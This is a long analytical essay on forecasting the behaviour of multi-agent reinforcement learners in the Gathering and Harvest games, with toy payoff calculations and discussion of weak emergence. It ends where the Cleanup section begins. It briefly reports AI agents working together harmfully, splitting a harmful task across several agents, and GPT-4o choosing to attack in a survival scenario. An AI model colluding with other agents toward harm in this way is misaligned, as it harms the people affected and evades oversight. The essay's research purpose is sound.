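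The rule for how apples regrow is in the game's code before training starts, but a co-player's trained policy does not exist yet. There is only a reward function and an untrained network. To describe the part of agent A's environment that co-player B's behaviour determines, a forecaster must work out what B will learn. That depends on how A behaves, which is what the forecaster was trying to predict.

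Agent A's best policy depends on agent B's, and vice versa. After training, a researcher can freeze B's policy and check whether A's policy is a best response to it. If it is, A's behaviour makes sense given its objective, which can show that nothing went wrong with A's learning. But the researcher hasn't predicted the outcome from A's objective alone, because B's policy, which is half of the outcome, came from the finished experiment.

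Knowing that all the agents have the same objective and see the same kind of environment is not enough to predict their joint behaviour. A forecaster might assume that such agents will all learn the same policy, but in the earlier driving example this implies only that the drivers choose the same side, not which side. In Chicken the assumption can be misleading. The two drivers have identical objectives, yet in both equilibria without random choices only one of them swerves. With the payoffs used earlier, the only equilibrium in which both follow the same rule has each driver swerve half the time, so they crash in a quarter of their meetings, and two learners are not guaranteed to settle there.

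In *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, Foster and Young (2001) prove that in some games, perfectly rational players who are uncertain about each other's payoffs cannot learn to predict each other's future behaviour, even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. According to the abstract of a 1999 version, predictions fail because the opponent can see what a player does in response to a prediction, and may then change what it does next. This result is about players inside the game, and an experimenter who knows every reward function and can rerun the training is better placed to make predictions. The result shows how badly forecasts can fail when they hold the co-players fixed, but it does not rule out forecasting the behaviour of a group of learning agents.

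### Direction and amount

Often we only need to predict the direction in which a group's behaviour will change, for example that agents will attack more when apples are scarcer. This is a weaker claim than "eight shots per hundred steps", but it can be much easier to defend. An agent gains nothing by removing a rival when apples are so plentiful that it can't eat them all, but when they are scarce it gains whatever the rival would have eaten. This reasoning holds for a wide range of co-players, provided that they eat apples and can be hit, so it works at level 2 without a detailed account of their policies. Predicting the number of shots does require such an account, because the number depends on how well the rival dodges and how often it fires back.

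A prediction of whether a behaviour will rise or fall can also fail when there are several equilibria. For example, two agents might each do best to fire 2 shots per hundred steps if the other fires fewer than 5, and 10 shots if the other fires more. Both firing 2 is an equilibrium, and so is both firing 10. If apples become scarcer and the two best rates rise to 3 and 12, agents fire more in either equilibrium. But if the pair trained with plentiful apples settled at 10 and the pair trained with scarce apples settled at 3, a comparison would show less firing under scarcity. The prediction is reliable only if both pairs settle in the same kind of equilibrium, or if the researcher trains many pairs and the mix of equilibria does not change much.

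Theory can sometimes supply a range instead. Van Damme describes a class of games in which each player's best choice rises or stays the same when the others' choices rise. These games have a smallest and a largest equilibrium, and every choice that a rational player can justify lies between them. For the two agents with plentiful apples, the range is 2 to 10 shots per hundred steps. This range is wide, but a rate of 20 would still refute the prediction.

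Philosophers who study emergence have met a similar split between general pattern and exact result. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls a large-scale feature of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the parts and the external conditions, including the starting state, but only by simulating the system step by step. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. The R pentomino, a starting pattern of five living cells, grows wildly, throws off smaller moving patterns and stops growing after 1,103 steps. Bedau argues that no shorter calculation gives this result, and that even an imaginary calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps.

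Small changes to the rules of the Game of Life can make the general pattern easy to predict. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau describes a version in which living cells survive only with exactly three living neighbours. Any starting pattern soon shrinks to a few small shapes that stay still or blink. In another version, where both birth and survival require exactly two living neighbours, a chaotic mixture of living and dead cells nearly always spreads across the grid. An observer can confidently predict the general outcome in each version, but must still run the system to learn which cells will be alive.

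Bedau adds that people discover these regularities by watching many runs, not by deriving them from the rules. The same caution applies to learning agents. If someone trains twenty groups in a game and fifteen become violent, they can reasonably give odds of about three to one that the next will too. That forecast is useful, but it is based on past outcomes rather than on an agent's objective.

It is harder to say whether the outcome of a training run is weakly emergent in Bedau's strict sense. His definition requires that no shortcut exists, not just that nobody has found one, and an equilibrium calculation is a shortcut whenever it gives the right answer. He also allows for weaker degrees, including features that a person could derive without simulation in principle but not in practice. Many results with learning agents probably belong in this category. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports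 the objection that weak emergence describes only the limits of our knowledge and not a fact about the system, but goes on to defend a metaphysical reading. *Setting the Demons Loose* argues that a system can be predictable even if no shortcut exists for calculating its behaviour. A laboratory can, for example, train a copy of the group beforehand with the same code and the same random numbers, which is a level 4 prediction that takes an unusually large amount of computation.

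### Forecasts and later explanations

A prediction of a group's behaviour has to be made before the run and rule out something that might have happened. After the run, it is easy to find an explanation for either of two opposite results. If agents attack each other more when apples are scarce, the explanation could be that each apple is worth fighting over. But more attacks when apples are plentiful could also be explained, since agents then lose little by taking time off to fire. Both explanations sound plausible and start from the same objective, a reward of 1 per apple, so a person who would have accepted either one did not predict the result.

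Published papers do not always make clear whether a result was predicted or explained afterwards. Leibo and colleagues describe the effect of a larger reward for joint captures in Wolfpack as "expected", but this is weak evidence of a forecast unless somebody wrote the expectation down beforehand. Network size had opposite effects in their two games, and they introduce their account of this with the words "This can be explained as follows". That account may well be correct, and it yields forecasts that others can test in new games, but for the original result it is an explanation given afterwards.

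In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) argues that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups, and that a group may have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has. He says of several recent incidents in which AI agents worked together in harmful ways that "None of this was unanticipated", and he cites earlier papers that warned of rogue swarms and of attackers splitting a harmful task among several agents. Those papers deserve credit for forecasting these kinds of event, but they did so by considering what groups of agents can do together. Nobody could have predicted the particular incidents from one agent's objective.

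## Aggression under scarcity: the Gathering game

In 2017 Leibo and colleagues used Gathering to test whether learning agents would come to attack each other when apples were scarce.

### The game and the training

Two players move around a grid and pick up apples. Each apple gives a reward of 1 to the player who takes it, then grows back after a fixed number of steps. Players can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a fixed time. Neither player is directly rewarded or penalized for this, so the only possible motive for firing is competition over apples.

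Leibo and colleagues trained agents under different combinations of apple respawn time and player removal time, and compared how often the agents fired. A longer respawn time makes apples scarcer, and a longer removal time keeps a player out of the game for longer after it is hit twice.

Each episode lasted 1,000 steps. At each step a player chose one of eight actions: moving in any of four directions, turning left or right, firing, or standing still. It received a colour image of its surroundings, reaching 15 squares ahead and 10 to each side. The image always showed the player in blue and its rival in red. Each player learned independently, using its own small deep Q-network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. Training ran for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes.

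### What the agents learned

Agents fired more often when apples grew back more slowly or when removed players stayed out of the game longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When an agent's rate of fire changed later, it almost always rose. At the highest levels of abundance, apples grew back faster than one player could collect them, and even the agents that gave the most weight to later rewards did not learn to attack.

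The paper calls the removal time "conflict-cost", but it is the removed player who loses that time. The player who fires benefits from a longer removal because it gets more time alone with the apples. The finding that agents fought more when conflict-cost was higher is therefore less odd than the term makes it sound. The attacker loses the time it spends chasing and aiming instead of collecting apples.

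It is less clear whether scarcity and long removal each lead to attacks on their own or only together. The paper's text says that agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce "or" the conflict-cost (the length of removal) was high, while the caption to the results describes environments that "combine" the two. The difference matters because an attacker that already has all the apples it can eat gains little from a long removal.

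Leibo and colleagues measured the payoffs for different combinations of respawn and removal time, and found that some did not produce a social dilemma. Most of the others were Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which greed is the temptation to remove a peaceful rival and take every apple, and fear is the fear of being the only victim. When both players attack, they tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A player who never fires at an aggressive rival is exposed to attack for just as much of the game but never gets that time alone. Mutual attack (P) therefore gives a player a higher payoff than being the only victim (S), but a lower one than mutual peace.

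### A toy model of an attack

A toy model with invented numbers illustrates the incentive to attack. Suppose the orchard supplies 0.2 apples a step, which is also the most one agent can gather. Two peaceful agents share the apples equally, so each gets 0.1 a step. A successful attack takes 8 steps, during which the attacker gathers nothing, and it removes the rival for 25 steps.

- Gain = removal time × (apples per step alone − apples per step when sharing) = 25 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 2.5 apples.
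- Cost = time spent attacking × apples per step when sharing = 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 apples.

The attack therefore gives the attacker a net gain of 1.7 apples. If the supply rises to 0.5 apples a step, each agent can gather its maximum of 0.2 even with the rival present. Removing the rival then gains nothing, and the attacker loses 1.6 apples over the 8 steps it spends attacking. If the supply stays at 0.2 but removal lasts only 5 steps, the attacker gains 0.5 apples but loses 0.8.

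In the toy model, when the apple supply is 0.2, attacking a peaceful rival is worthwhile only if removal lasts more than 8 steps. When removal lasts 25 steps, the supply has to be below about 0.3. An attack is therefore worthwhile only if apples are fairly scarce and removal is fairly long, which fits the word "combine" better than "or".

These sums leave out discounting. At γ = 0.99, the value in the main experiment, the gain shrinks to about 2.05 and the loss to about 0.77, so the attack still yields a net gain. At γ = 0.9 it would not, because the loss comes before the apples.

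The same numbers can fill in a full payoff table. Suppose an aggressive agent attacks again whenever its rival returns, a victim keeps gathering its usual share until it is removed, and two aggressive agents each win half of their fights. Each payoff below is the average number of apples an agent gets over one attack and the removal that follows, without discounting.

| Supply per step | Removal time | Both peaceful (R) | Both attack (P) | Only victim (S) | Only attacker (T) | Type of game |
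|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 steps | 3.3 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 5.0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0.5 | 25 steps | 6.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 5.0 | Stag Hunt |
| 0.2 | 5 steps | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | No dilemma |

When apples are scarce and removed players stay out for a long time, attacking is the better choice whatever the rival does, as it was in most of the dilemmas that Leibo and colleagues measured. If players return quickly, they do better by not attacking, regardless of the rival's choice.

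In the row with plentiful apples, an agent's best choice depends on its rival. Against a peaceful rival, an agent gets 5.0 apples by attacking and 6.6 by staying peaceful. Against a rival that always attacks, it gets 2.5 by fighting back and only 1.6 by staying peaceful. Fighting back helps because it keeps the agent in the game for more of the time, not because it wins a bigger share of the apples, since there are enough for both.

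### What one agent's objective predicts

The objective "one unit of reward per apple" (level 1) does not mention beams, and an agent with this objective in an orchard without a beam would never attack anyone. Once the forecaster adds the rules of the game and a peaceful co-player whose policy is to hold still (level 2), the toy calculation gives the direction of the result. Attacking increases the agent's reward when apples are scarce and a hit removes the co-player for a long time, but not when either condition changes. The results of Leibo and colleagues go in this direction. They also wrote that they wanted to test whether conflict would emerge when apples were scarce, so scarcity was at least part of their question before they used it to explain the results.

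This is a fairly strong success for level 2, since attacking is not part of the objective. An agent can learn to attack without a built-in preference for conflict if a rival eats apples the agent could have eaten and the agent has some way of removing that rival from the orchard for long enough.

But the direction is less certain when apples are plentiful, because it then depends on the co-player. In the toy model's Stag Hunt, peace and mutual attack are both equilibria, so predicting that two learners will end up at peace requires an assumption about where they start. They may reach peace because untrained agents act at random. Only about one action in eight is a shot, and most shots presumably miss, so each agent starts with a co-player that is closer to harmless than to hostile. This is a level 4 argument, and two agents that were already good shots at the start might keep attacking each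 other even with the same supply of apples.

The toy model also does not imply that shooting must keep increasing with scarcity. If the supply falls from 0.2 to 0.05 apples a step, the gain from an attack drops to about 0.63 apples and the loss to 0.2. Attacking is still worthwhile, but the advantage is now about 0.4 apples instead of 1.7. A learner with noisy estimates might take longer to notice such a small difference, but it also loses less by experimenting with the beam. The graph that Leibo and colleagues published on DeepMind's website shows aggressiveness rising with scarcity, but a forecaster could not have predicted the shape of that curve from the value of an apple.

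### Is "aggression" the right word?

Leibo and colleagues called an agent's rate of fire its "aggressiveness" and wrote that agents had learned "highly aggressive" policies. In February 2017, HuffPost UK used the second phrase in a headline, *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants*. The article promised an insight into the "psychology" of selfish machines, but it also explained that the agents "played fair" while there were enough apples. IBTimes UK's *Google's DeepMind tests AI vs AI to see if they become 'aggressive'* also quoted "highly aggressive" and linked it to the shortage of apples.

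Two reprints of a Bloomberg story by Jeremy Kahn had headlines about killing, although players removed from Gathering always return. TechCentral's version was titled *When our robot overlords arrive, will they decide to kill us*, and another appeared as *Google DeepMind Researches Why Robots Kill or Cooperate*. Kahn described the finding that larger networks fired more as chilling, but he also reported Leibo's view that whether agents cooperate or compete depends strongly on their environment. Morris (2017) was less alarmed in *Google is Studying How Robots Will Collaborate*, which presented the work to Fortune readers as a study of how learning machines work together and occasionally fail to.

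The researchers' account on DeepMind's website is much calmer, describing "rational agents" that "peacefully coexist" when there are enough apples. As apples become scarcer, the agents learn that removing the other player can give them time alone to collect the rest. The account attributes the attacks entirely to the supply of apples and does not suggest hostility.

Aggression usually suggests anger or a wish to do harm, but little in these agents could correspond to either. Leibo and colleagues note that their agents have no internal variables that directly match the factors psychologists use to explain human cooperation, such as trust or emotion. Leibo told Bloomberg that the agents had no short-term memory and so could not infer anything about each other's intentions. Each agent chooses its actions from the image in front of it and cannot remember who fired first, so it is hard to see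 how it could hold a grudge.

The word "aggressive" is also a poor guide to why an agent fires, because the measurement counts every shot equally, including shots that miss and shots at a rival who has been attacking all along. In the toy orchard with plentiful apples, an agent might fire only because its rival does, which people would normally call self-defence, and still get a high score for aggressiveness. The word is acceptable as shorthand for "fires often", which is how the paper defines it.

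Loukides (2017), writing for the technology publisher O'Reilly in *Artificial intelligence*, argued that we learn "nothing at all" from the experiment, and that people who don't want agents to shoot shouldn't give them guns. He has a point, because the designers did put the beam in the game, and a short calculation shows why a player might use it. But the agents had the same beam in every version of Gathering and used it much less when apples were plentiful, so having a beam doesn't by itself determine how much they shoot. The column's subtitle, "Machines learn what we teach them", is true here only in a loose sense, since the designers rewarded the agents for collecting apples and the agents learned to shoot because it helped with that.

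### Later versions of the experiment

The 2017 agents were simple compared with those in later work on the same games. Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison of respawn and removal times with newer learning algorithms in 2025 or 2026, so the original result remains largely unreplicated. The experiments that do exist change something else as well.

In *FoRL Spring 2023 Project Report*, a student project at ETH Zürich, Ji, Qin and Lei (2023) rebuilt Gathering for agents with a memory, trained with a newer policy-gradient method, PPO. They found that a central planner handing out extra rewards could not make the agents more cooperative. They kept the respawn time fixed at 3 steps, so their results don't show how scarcity affects such agents.

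*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) measured the same type of payoffs in a related game, a two-agent version of Harvest in which agents can stun each other. Agents that left each other alone and sometimes waited for apples to grow back earned about 0.3 each. Agents that stunned each other and stripped the orchard earned about 0.06, and the four payoffs again formed a Prisoner's Dilemma. However, the defectors both stunned each other and overharvested. Some of the loss comes from apples that never grew back, and the figures don't show how much is due to fighting.

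The recent experiment most similar to the original, in Gallego's *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), used ten players instead of two, and language models wrote their policies as computer programs. The Gathering map had about 120 places where apples grew. Apples took 25 steps to grow back, and two hits removed a player for 25 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a program, then revised it three times using feedback on its performance. In one condition the feedback was only the average reward per agent. The other condition added measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, although the model's instructions were still to maximise reward per agent.

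Gallego then looked at the code from representative runs. A program from the reward-only condition gave each agent a vertical strip of the map, but it also contained a combat routine. Agents fired whenever one more hit would remove an opponent straight ahead, chased wounded opponents within 8 squares, and fled when they were one hit from removal themselves. A program from the condition with social measures assigned every square to the agent that could reach it soonest, and its agents never fired.

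The combat routine more likely came from what the language model had already learned about games with beams and rivals than from selfish reward, which led to violence in the older result. The instructions probably contributed too, since they included a ready-made function for finding "opponents". The objective gave the model no good reason to write a combat routine. All ten players ran the same program, and the score was their average reward, so if one copy removed another, its gain came out of the other's share. In the toy model's scarce orchard, two copies of an aggressive program get 2.5 apples each, while two copies of a peaceful one get 3.3 each.

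The fighting may not have reduced efficiency much. Average efficiency with Gemini was 4.58 apples per step in the reward-only condition and 4.59 with the social measures. With Sonnet it was 3.47 and 3.53, and individual Sonnet runs with the social measures ranged from 1.60 to 4.58. Gallego argues that combat wastes actions, which is surely right for the program he examined, but we can't tell from these averages how many were wasted. The two programs also divided up the map differently.

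How often agents attack can also depend on who they play with. In a small version of Cleanup, *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) reports that agents trained with the paper's cooperative method zapped more when they played with PPO-trained agents than when they played with their own kind. The rules were the same in both cases, so the difference could not have been predicted from the rules and one agent's objective alone. More zapping did not mean lower total welfare, which was 18 ± 5 in the mixed pairing and 14 ± 5 when PPO agents played each other, a small difference given the spread.

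Language-model agents not trained for the game can differ even more. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put pairs of agents in a world with no food left. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials and GPT-4.1 in none. Describing the situation as a game cut GPT-4o's rate to 16.7 per cent.

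## Depletion of a shared resource: the Harvest game

In Gathering, apples grew back after a fixed time whatever the players did, so two agents could fight over the supply but never destroy it. Fisheries and pastures regrow from what their users leave behind, so overuse can destroy them. Economists and political scientists have long disagreed about whether people who share such a resource will leave enough for it to recover.

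H. Scott Gordon argued in a 1954 article on fisheries that where anyone may fish, boats keep joining until the catch barely covers their costs. In Garrett Hardin's example, herders ruin a shared pasture for much the same reason. Perolat and colleagues explain more generally that people keep taking as long as they gain more from one extra unit than they lose through their own share of the damage. If twelve people share a resource, and taking a unit worth 1 destroys 4 units of later growth, the taker's share of that loss is only a third of a unit. But Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) documented communities that had avoided ruin by making and enforcing their own rules.

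Perolat and colleagues trained agents that could not negotiate or make rules and had to learn everything by trial and error. They did this partly because they thought standard game theory could no longer provide predictions when a resource changes over space and time.

### The orchard and its regrowth rule

Perolat and colleagues called their environment the commons game, and many later papers call it Harvest. Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021) used it in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* under the name Gathering, which can confuse readers who know the two-player game of that name.

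An agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it picks. At every step, an empty spot can grow a new apple with a probability that depends on how many apples lie within two squares of it. *SocialJax* uses the same kind of rule with lower probabilities. The average waits in the table assume that the number of neighbouring apples stays the same.

| Apples within two squares | Chance per step, Perolat and colleagues | Average wait | Chance per step, *SocialJax* | Average wait |
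|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 steps | 0.001 | 1,000 steps |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps | 0.025 | 40 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps | 0.025 | 40 steps |

An isolated patch with one apple left can still recover. If all twelve squares within reach of that apple can bear fruit, each has a 1 per cent chance per step, and the first new apple appears after about 9 steps on average. Growth then speeds up as the patch fills. But if an agent eats the last apple, the patch stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode.

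The agents were independent learners with the same small deep Q-networks as in Gathering. They saw 20 squares ahead and 10 to each side. They could fire a beam five squares wide, and a single hit removed another agent for 25 steps. The paper gives the beam's length as 10 squares for the main training run and 20 in the appendix. As in Gathering, firing brought no reward or penalty. Perolat and colleagues used twelve agents in their experiments on territory, but do not state how many they used in the main run.

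### A lone agent and the last apple

Before training a group, Perolat and colleagues trained a single agent on a small map where a player moving at random sometimes eats every apple, so the agent could have depleted its own supply. Its returns improved steadily, and it came close to the best possible policy for that map, which is to harvest without exhausting the apples.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the presence of other agents might change this. Suppose the last apple in a patch is worth 1 if an agent eats it now, and 4 if the agent leaves it, because the patch will then produce four apples later. A lone agent leaves it, unless the wait is long enough for discounting to cancel the gain. At γ = 0.99, four apples that arrive together are worth more than one apple now if they arrive within about 138 steps. At γ = 0.9, they would have to arrive within about 13 steps.

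If we add eleven co-players who each take the apple with probability 0.2, it survives only if all eleven leave it, which happens with probability 0.8¹¹, or about 0.086. Leaving the apple is then worth about 4 × 0.086 = 0.34, so the agent does better to eat it. The agent's objective and the patch's growth rule are the same as before.

Leaving the apple becomes worthwhile again if the co-players are less likely to take it or if there are fewer of them. With eleven co-players, each must take it with a probability below about 0.12. If the probability stays at 0.2, leaving the apple is worthwhile with six co-players (about 1.05) but not with seven (about 0.84).

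The calculation rests on the generous assumption that an agent who leaves the last apple will collect all four later apples itself. This assumption matters most when nobody else is greedy. If eleven restrained co-players let the agent have the later apples, leaving the last apple is worth 4, so universal restraint and universal grabbing are both equilibria, as in a Stag Hunt. If all twelve agents share the later apples equally, leaving it is worth only 0.33 even when everyone else is restrained, so each agent does better to take it, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

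*SocialJax* measured payoffs closer to those of the Stag Hunt. It mixed cooperators, trained on a shared reward, with defectors, trained only on their own. In Harvest, an agent did better by cooperating if all its co-players cooperated, but better by defecting if some of them defected. On an open map, a single defector badly hurt everyone because it usually ate the last apple in each patch it visited. The cooperators had learned to leave more apples unpicked, and they picked even fewer when a defector was present.

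### Three phases of learning

When Perolat and colleagues trained a group of agents on a large open map, the group's behaviour went through three phases, which the researchers named naivety, tragedy and maturity.

The naive phase lasted about 900 episodes. At first the agents wandered at random and ate any apples they found. This left the orchard healthy, and efficiency was close to its peak. The agents then learned to head for dense clusters of apples. They found no benefit in firing the beam and mostly stopped, so peace rose. Sustainability fell slowly as they collected their apples earlier in the episode.

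In the tragedy phase, the agents had become so quick at harvesting that the apples had no time to grow back. Sustainability dropped sharply, and efficiency fell with it. At the low point around episode 1,500, the agents collected less than half as many apples as when they acted at random, and they had stripped the orchard about halfway through the episode. A researcher who looked only at the falling returns might have concluded that the learning algorithm was broken, even though each agent had become better at harvesting.

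The maturity phase began when agents in a nearly bare orchard learned that they could remove a rival and eat the apple it would have taken. They then fired in less and less desperate situations, and peace declined steadily. Meanwhile, efficiency and sustainability recovered and ended slightly above where they had started. Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to the beam. An agent hit by it is out of the game for 25 steps and eats nothing, so constant fighting reduces the number of agents eating apples. They also plotted equality, but they do not discuss it in their account of the three phases.

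In the toy example, the last apple is worth leaving only if the chance that a given co-player takes it falls from 0.2 to about 0.12. Agents would have to hit each co-player often enough to keep it out of the game for about 41 per cent of the time. With a 25-step removal, that means hitting it after about every 36 steps of play, which would leave about seven of the twelve agents in play at any moment. If a hit removed an agent for only 5 steps, its rivals would have to hit it after every 7 steps of play. A much weaker beam might therefore fail to protect the apples, though Perolat and colleagues report no experiment on this.

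The researchers also trained agents without the beam on the same open map. These agents finished training with considerably lower sustainability and often stripped the orchard before the end of the episode. This comparison is the best evidence that fighting protected the apples. Without the comparison, the agents might seem to have simply learned restraint after some 600 episodes of depleting the orchard. The evidence would be stronger if readers knew how many training runs it was based on. In the reviews published by NIPS (2017), which accepted the paper, a reviewer raised that question about the main training curves, and the published caption still gives no number.

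This hardly seems like the kind of success Ostrom described, because her communities managed their resources by agreement, while these agents preserved the orchard by frequently shooting each other. Perolat and colleagues themselves put "solved" in quotation marks when they describe it. They point out that other animals also manage shared resources, and suggest that trial and error may sometimes be enough to do so without advanced reasoning, though these agents are an example of that only if constant fighting counts as management.

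### Territories, walls and inequality

If an agent could keep all others away from a patch, the patch would in effect be private, and the agent would have the same reason to preserve it as an agent living alone. Perolat and colleagues tested whether an agent would discover this by giving the beam to only one of twelve agents.

All twelve agents had the same objective, but only the armed one harvested sustainably. It learned to hold a territory smaller than the area the others used, drove them off with the beam and generally kept its apples growing. The eleven unarmed agents had most of the map and generally stripped it. As a result, the armed agent collected more apples from its small area than each of the others did from a much larger one.

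In the next experiment, all twelve agents had the beam, and walls divided the map into four regions. An agent can guard a region with a single doorway much more easily than one with several. Perolat and colleagues compared four maps:

- one entrance to each region
- one entrance to each region, with the apples in the top left region planted closer together so that they grew back faster
- two additional entrances to each region
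- no inner walls

All the maps had the same number and arrangement of apples, except the one with the richer corner. Inequality was greater where exclusion was easier. To see whether the same agent stayed ahead, the researchers tracked the top earner from the first 1,000 episodes through the rest of training. With several entrances or no walls, an early lead brought no lasting advantage. With one entrance per region, the first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the reward for a long time. The others eventually caught up, except on the map with the richer corner.

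The beam thus kept apples growing, but where doorways were narrow it also let one agent take most of them. The efficiency figure alone does not reflect this inequality, since it measures only the total number of apples eaten.

### Predicting restraint, ruin and territory

A forecaster who knows only that each apple gives a reward of 1 (level 1) cannot tell whether an agent will harvest with restraint or destroy its supply. If the forecaster also knows the regrowth rule and that the agent is alone in the orchard, they can predict restraint, because a lone agent that destroys its supply could always earn more by harvesting less greedily. This is the easiest case of level 2, because the forecaster does not have to specify how any co-players behave.

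When several agents share the orchard, the same objective leads them to ruin it. Level 2 predicts that an agent will be greedy if the forecaster assumes that its co-players are greedy, but this assumes half of the outcome. With restrained co-players, the toy calculation can favour restraint. At level 3, where all the agents respond to each other, the Stag Hunt version has one equilibrium in which the orchard survives and another in which it does not. The history of training helps to predict which one the agents will reach. In the first 900 episodes, apples were plentiful and the agents were learning to reach them quickly. By the time last apples became common, each agent's co-players were practised at grabbing them. This level 4 argument is easier to make now than it would have been in 2016.

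A theory of the whole game does not always predict that the resource will run out, either. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) analyses several populations that draw on one resource, each with a decision-maker that sets how much it extracts. The game has only one equilibrium in which all the decision-makers behave alike. The more populations there are, the smaller the resource is in this equilibrium, but under some conditions it never runs out. Even at level 3, a forecaster needs to know how the resource responds to use before predicting a tragedy.

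Territorial behavior is fairly predictable when only one agent has a beam. The eleven others will probably strip whatever they can reach, so the armed agent gains by driving them off. It then has the same reason as a lone agent to leave the last apple. This reasoning works at level 2 if the forecaster already expects the others to be greedy, but the forecaster cannot use it to predict which corner of the map the armed agent will choose.

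When all twelve agents are armed and the regions have narrow doorways, every agent would gain from owning a region, but there are only four. A level 3 forecaster could reasonably expect unequal returns. The agents are alike, and the winner is whichever one first learns to exclude the others, so who wins depends on the random choices of a particular training run. Predicting the winner would take level 4 and might require running the training.

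The protection of the orchard through fighting is the hardest of these results to classify. No agent's objective includes the health of the orchard, and an agent fires because it can then eat an apple that a rival would have eaten. If the agents fight constantly and each hit removes one for 25 steps, fewer of them will be eating at any time. But it is difficult to predict that they will fight enough to protect the orchard.

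The payoffs for fighting also changed during training, although the rules did not. After 500 episodes, whenever one agent switched from a policy that used the beam to one that did not, the others earned less. After 3,000 episodes, once more than five agents were not using the beam, a further switch helped the agents that still fired and hurt those that did not. The incentives depended on what the agents had learned to do, so a forecaster could not have determined them from the game's code.

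A recent replication makes it more likely that the recovery belongs at level 4. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, report that agents with deep Q-networks again went through the tragedy and then gradually recovered. Agents trained on the same reward with PPO, a newer policy-gradient method, overharvested and never recovered, even with prolonged training and a range of settings. If both findings hold up, someone who knew the game and every agent's objective could not have predicted whether the orchard would recover without also knowing the learning algorithm.

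Caftory and colleagues suggest a tentative explanation. PPO learns from its agents' current behaviour, so once all of them are greedy, it has little else to learn from. They did not test this directly, but they showed that PPO agents can escape greedy behaviour when the reward changes. They trained a separate network to predict which of two whole episodes had gone better for the group, then used its output as each agent's reward. When episodes were judged by efficiency, the agents moved to stable, sustainable harvesting. In one of the two versions of the method, the learned reward for eating an apple with no neighbours was lower than for eating one with apples on all four sides. The learned reward thus included the value of leaving the last apple, which each agent had to discover for itself under the original reward of 1 per apple.

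### The influence of the map

One could object that much of this behaviour was built into the maps. Perolat and colleagues designed the large open map so that one agent could not eat all the apples, while several together could do it easily. They tested the lone agent on a different, smaller map, so the comparison between one agent and many changes the map as well as the number of agents. They then added rooms with doorways and found that agents guarded the doors. On this view, the results reflect how the designers laid out the apples and walls, and we can learn very little from them about shared resources in general.

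One map cannot establish a general law, as the objection says. But the lone agent's test was not an easy one, since the small map was the one a single careless player could ruin. The experiments with walls deliberately varied the layout. Three of those maps had the same apples in the same places, so their differences in inequality come from the walls and entrances. Agents with this objective share less equally where they can shut each other out. A forecast at level 2 or above is supposed to depend on the environment, so this dependence on layout is expected.

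Depletion occurs on more than one map layout. *SocialJax* trained PPO agents on an open map, a map with two rooms that each have one entrance, and a map whose rooms each have two entrances, so that guarding a room takes two agents. The table compares agents rewarded only for their own apples with agents that all receive the same reward.

| Map | Return, own reward | Return, shared reward | Apples left, own reward | Apples left, shared reward |
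|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 | 420 | 0.9 | 23.7 |
| Two rooms, one entrance each | 71 | 338 | 1.7 | 17.6 |
| Two rooms, two entrances each | 69 | 342 | 1.4 | 17.8 |

Selfish agents depleted all three maps, under a different regrowth rule from the one in the 2017 experiments. The rooms barely helped these agents, but they did limit the damage a single defector could do to a group of cooperators, because the defector had to find its way from one room to the other.

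This is a weaker result for territory than the one from 2017. If an agent had learned to guard a room and harvest it sustainably, the selfish agents' returns would probably be well above 71. The learning algorithm may be responsible, since PPO agents also failed to recover in Caftory and colleagues' experiments. A shared network may also be responsible. The agents behind the main training curves in *SocialJax* all use one network, and if the same is true of the agents in the table, none could learn to guard a doorway before the others, as the agents that took territory in 2017 did.

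The beam is easier to object to than the walls. In earlier laboratory experiments, human players could pay a fee to fine each other. Perolat and colleagues argued that a beam is more realistic because it acts within the game instead of only on the scores. A NIPS reviewer was not persuaded and thought the two might simply be different incentives. The difference matters because the beam takes a player out of action, while a fined player stays in the orchard and can still eat. Fines could protect the apples only by teaching players to harvest less. The finding that conflict protects a resource therefore holds for conflict that takes participants out of action, and perhaps not for other kinds.

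Fighting does not reliably help, even when agents have a beam. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) trained agents with social preferences in a version of Harvest, and one combination of learner and settings collapsed into beam fights. Dividing the resource into territories has better support, from evidence outside these simulations. Perolat and colleagues cite field studies of lobster fisheries where crews divide up the water, and a laboratory experiment in which people playing a similar harvesting game often split the resource into separate plots.

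## Free-riding on a public good: the Cleanup game

Hughes and colleagues introduced Cleanup in 2018 as an example of a public goods dilemma, and used Harvest as their example of a commons dilemma. In Cleanup, the orchard depends on a river that keeps filling with waste, so no apples grow if every agent stands idle, whereas an idle agent in Harvest does the orchard no harm.

### The river and the orchard

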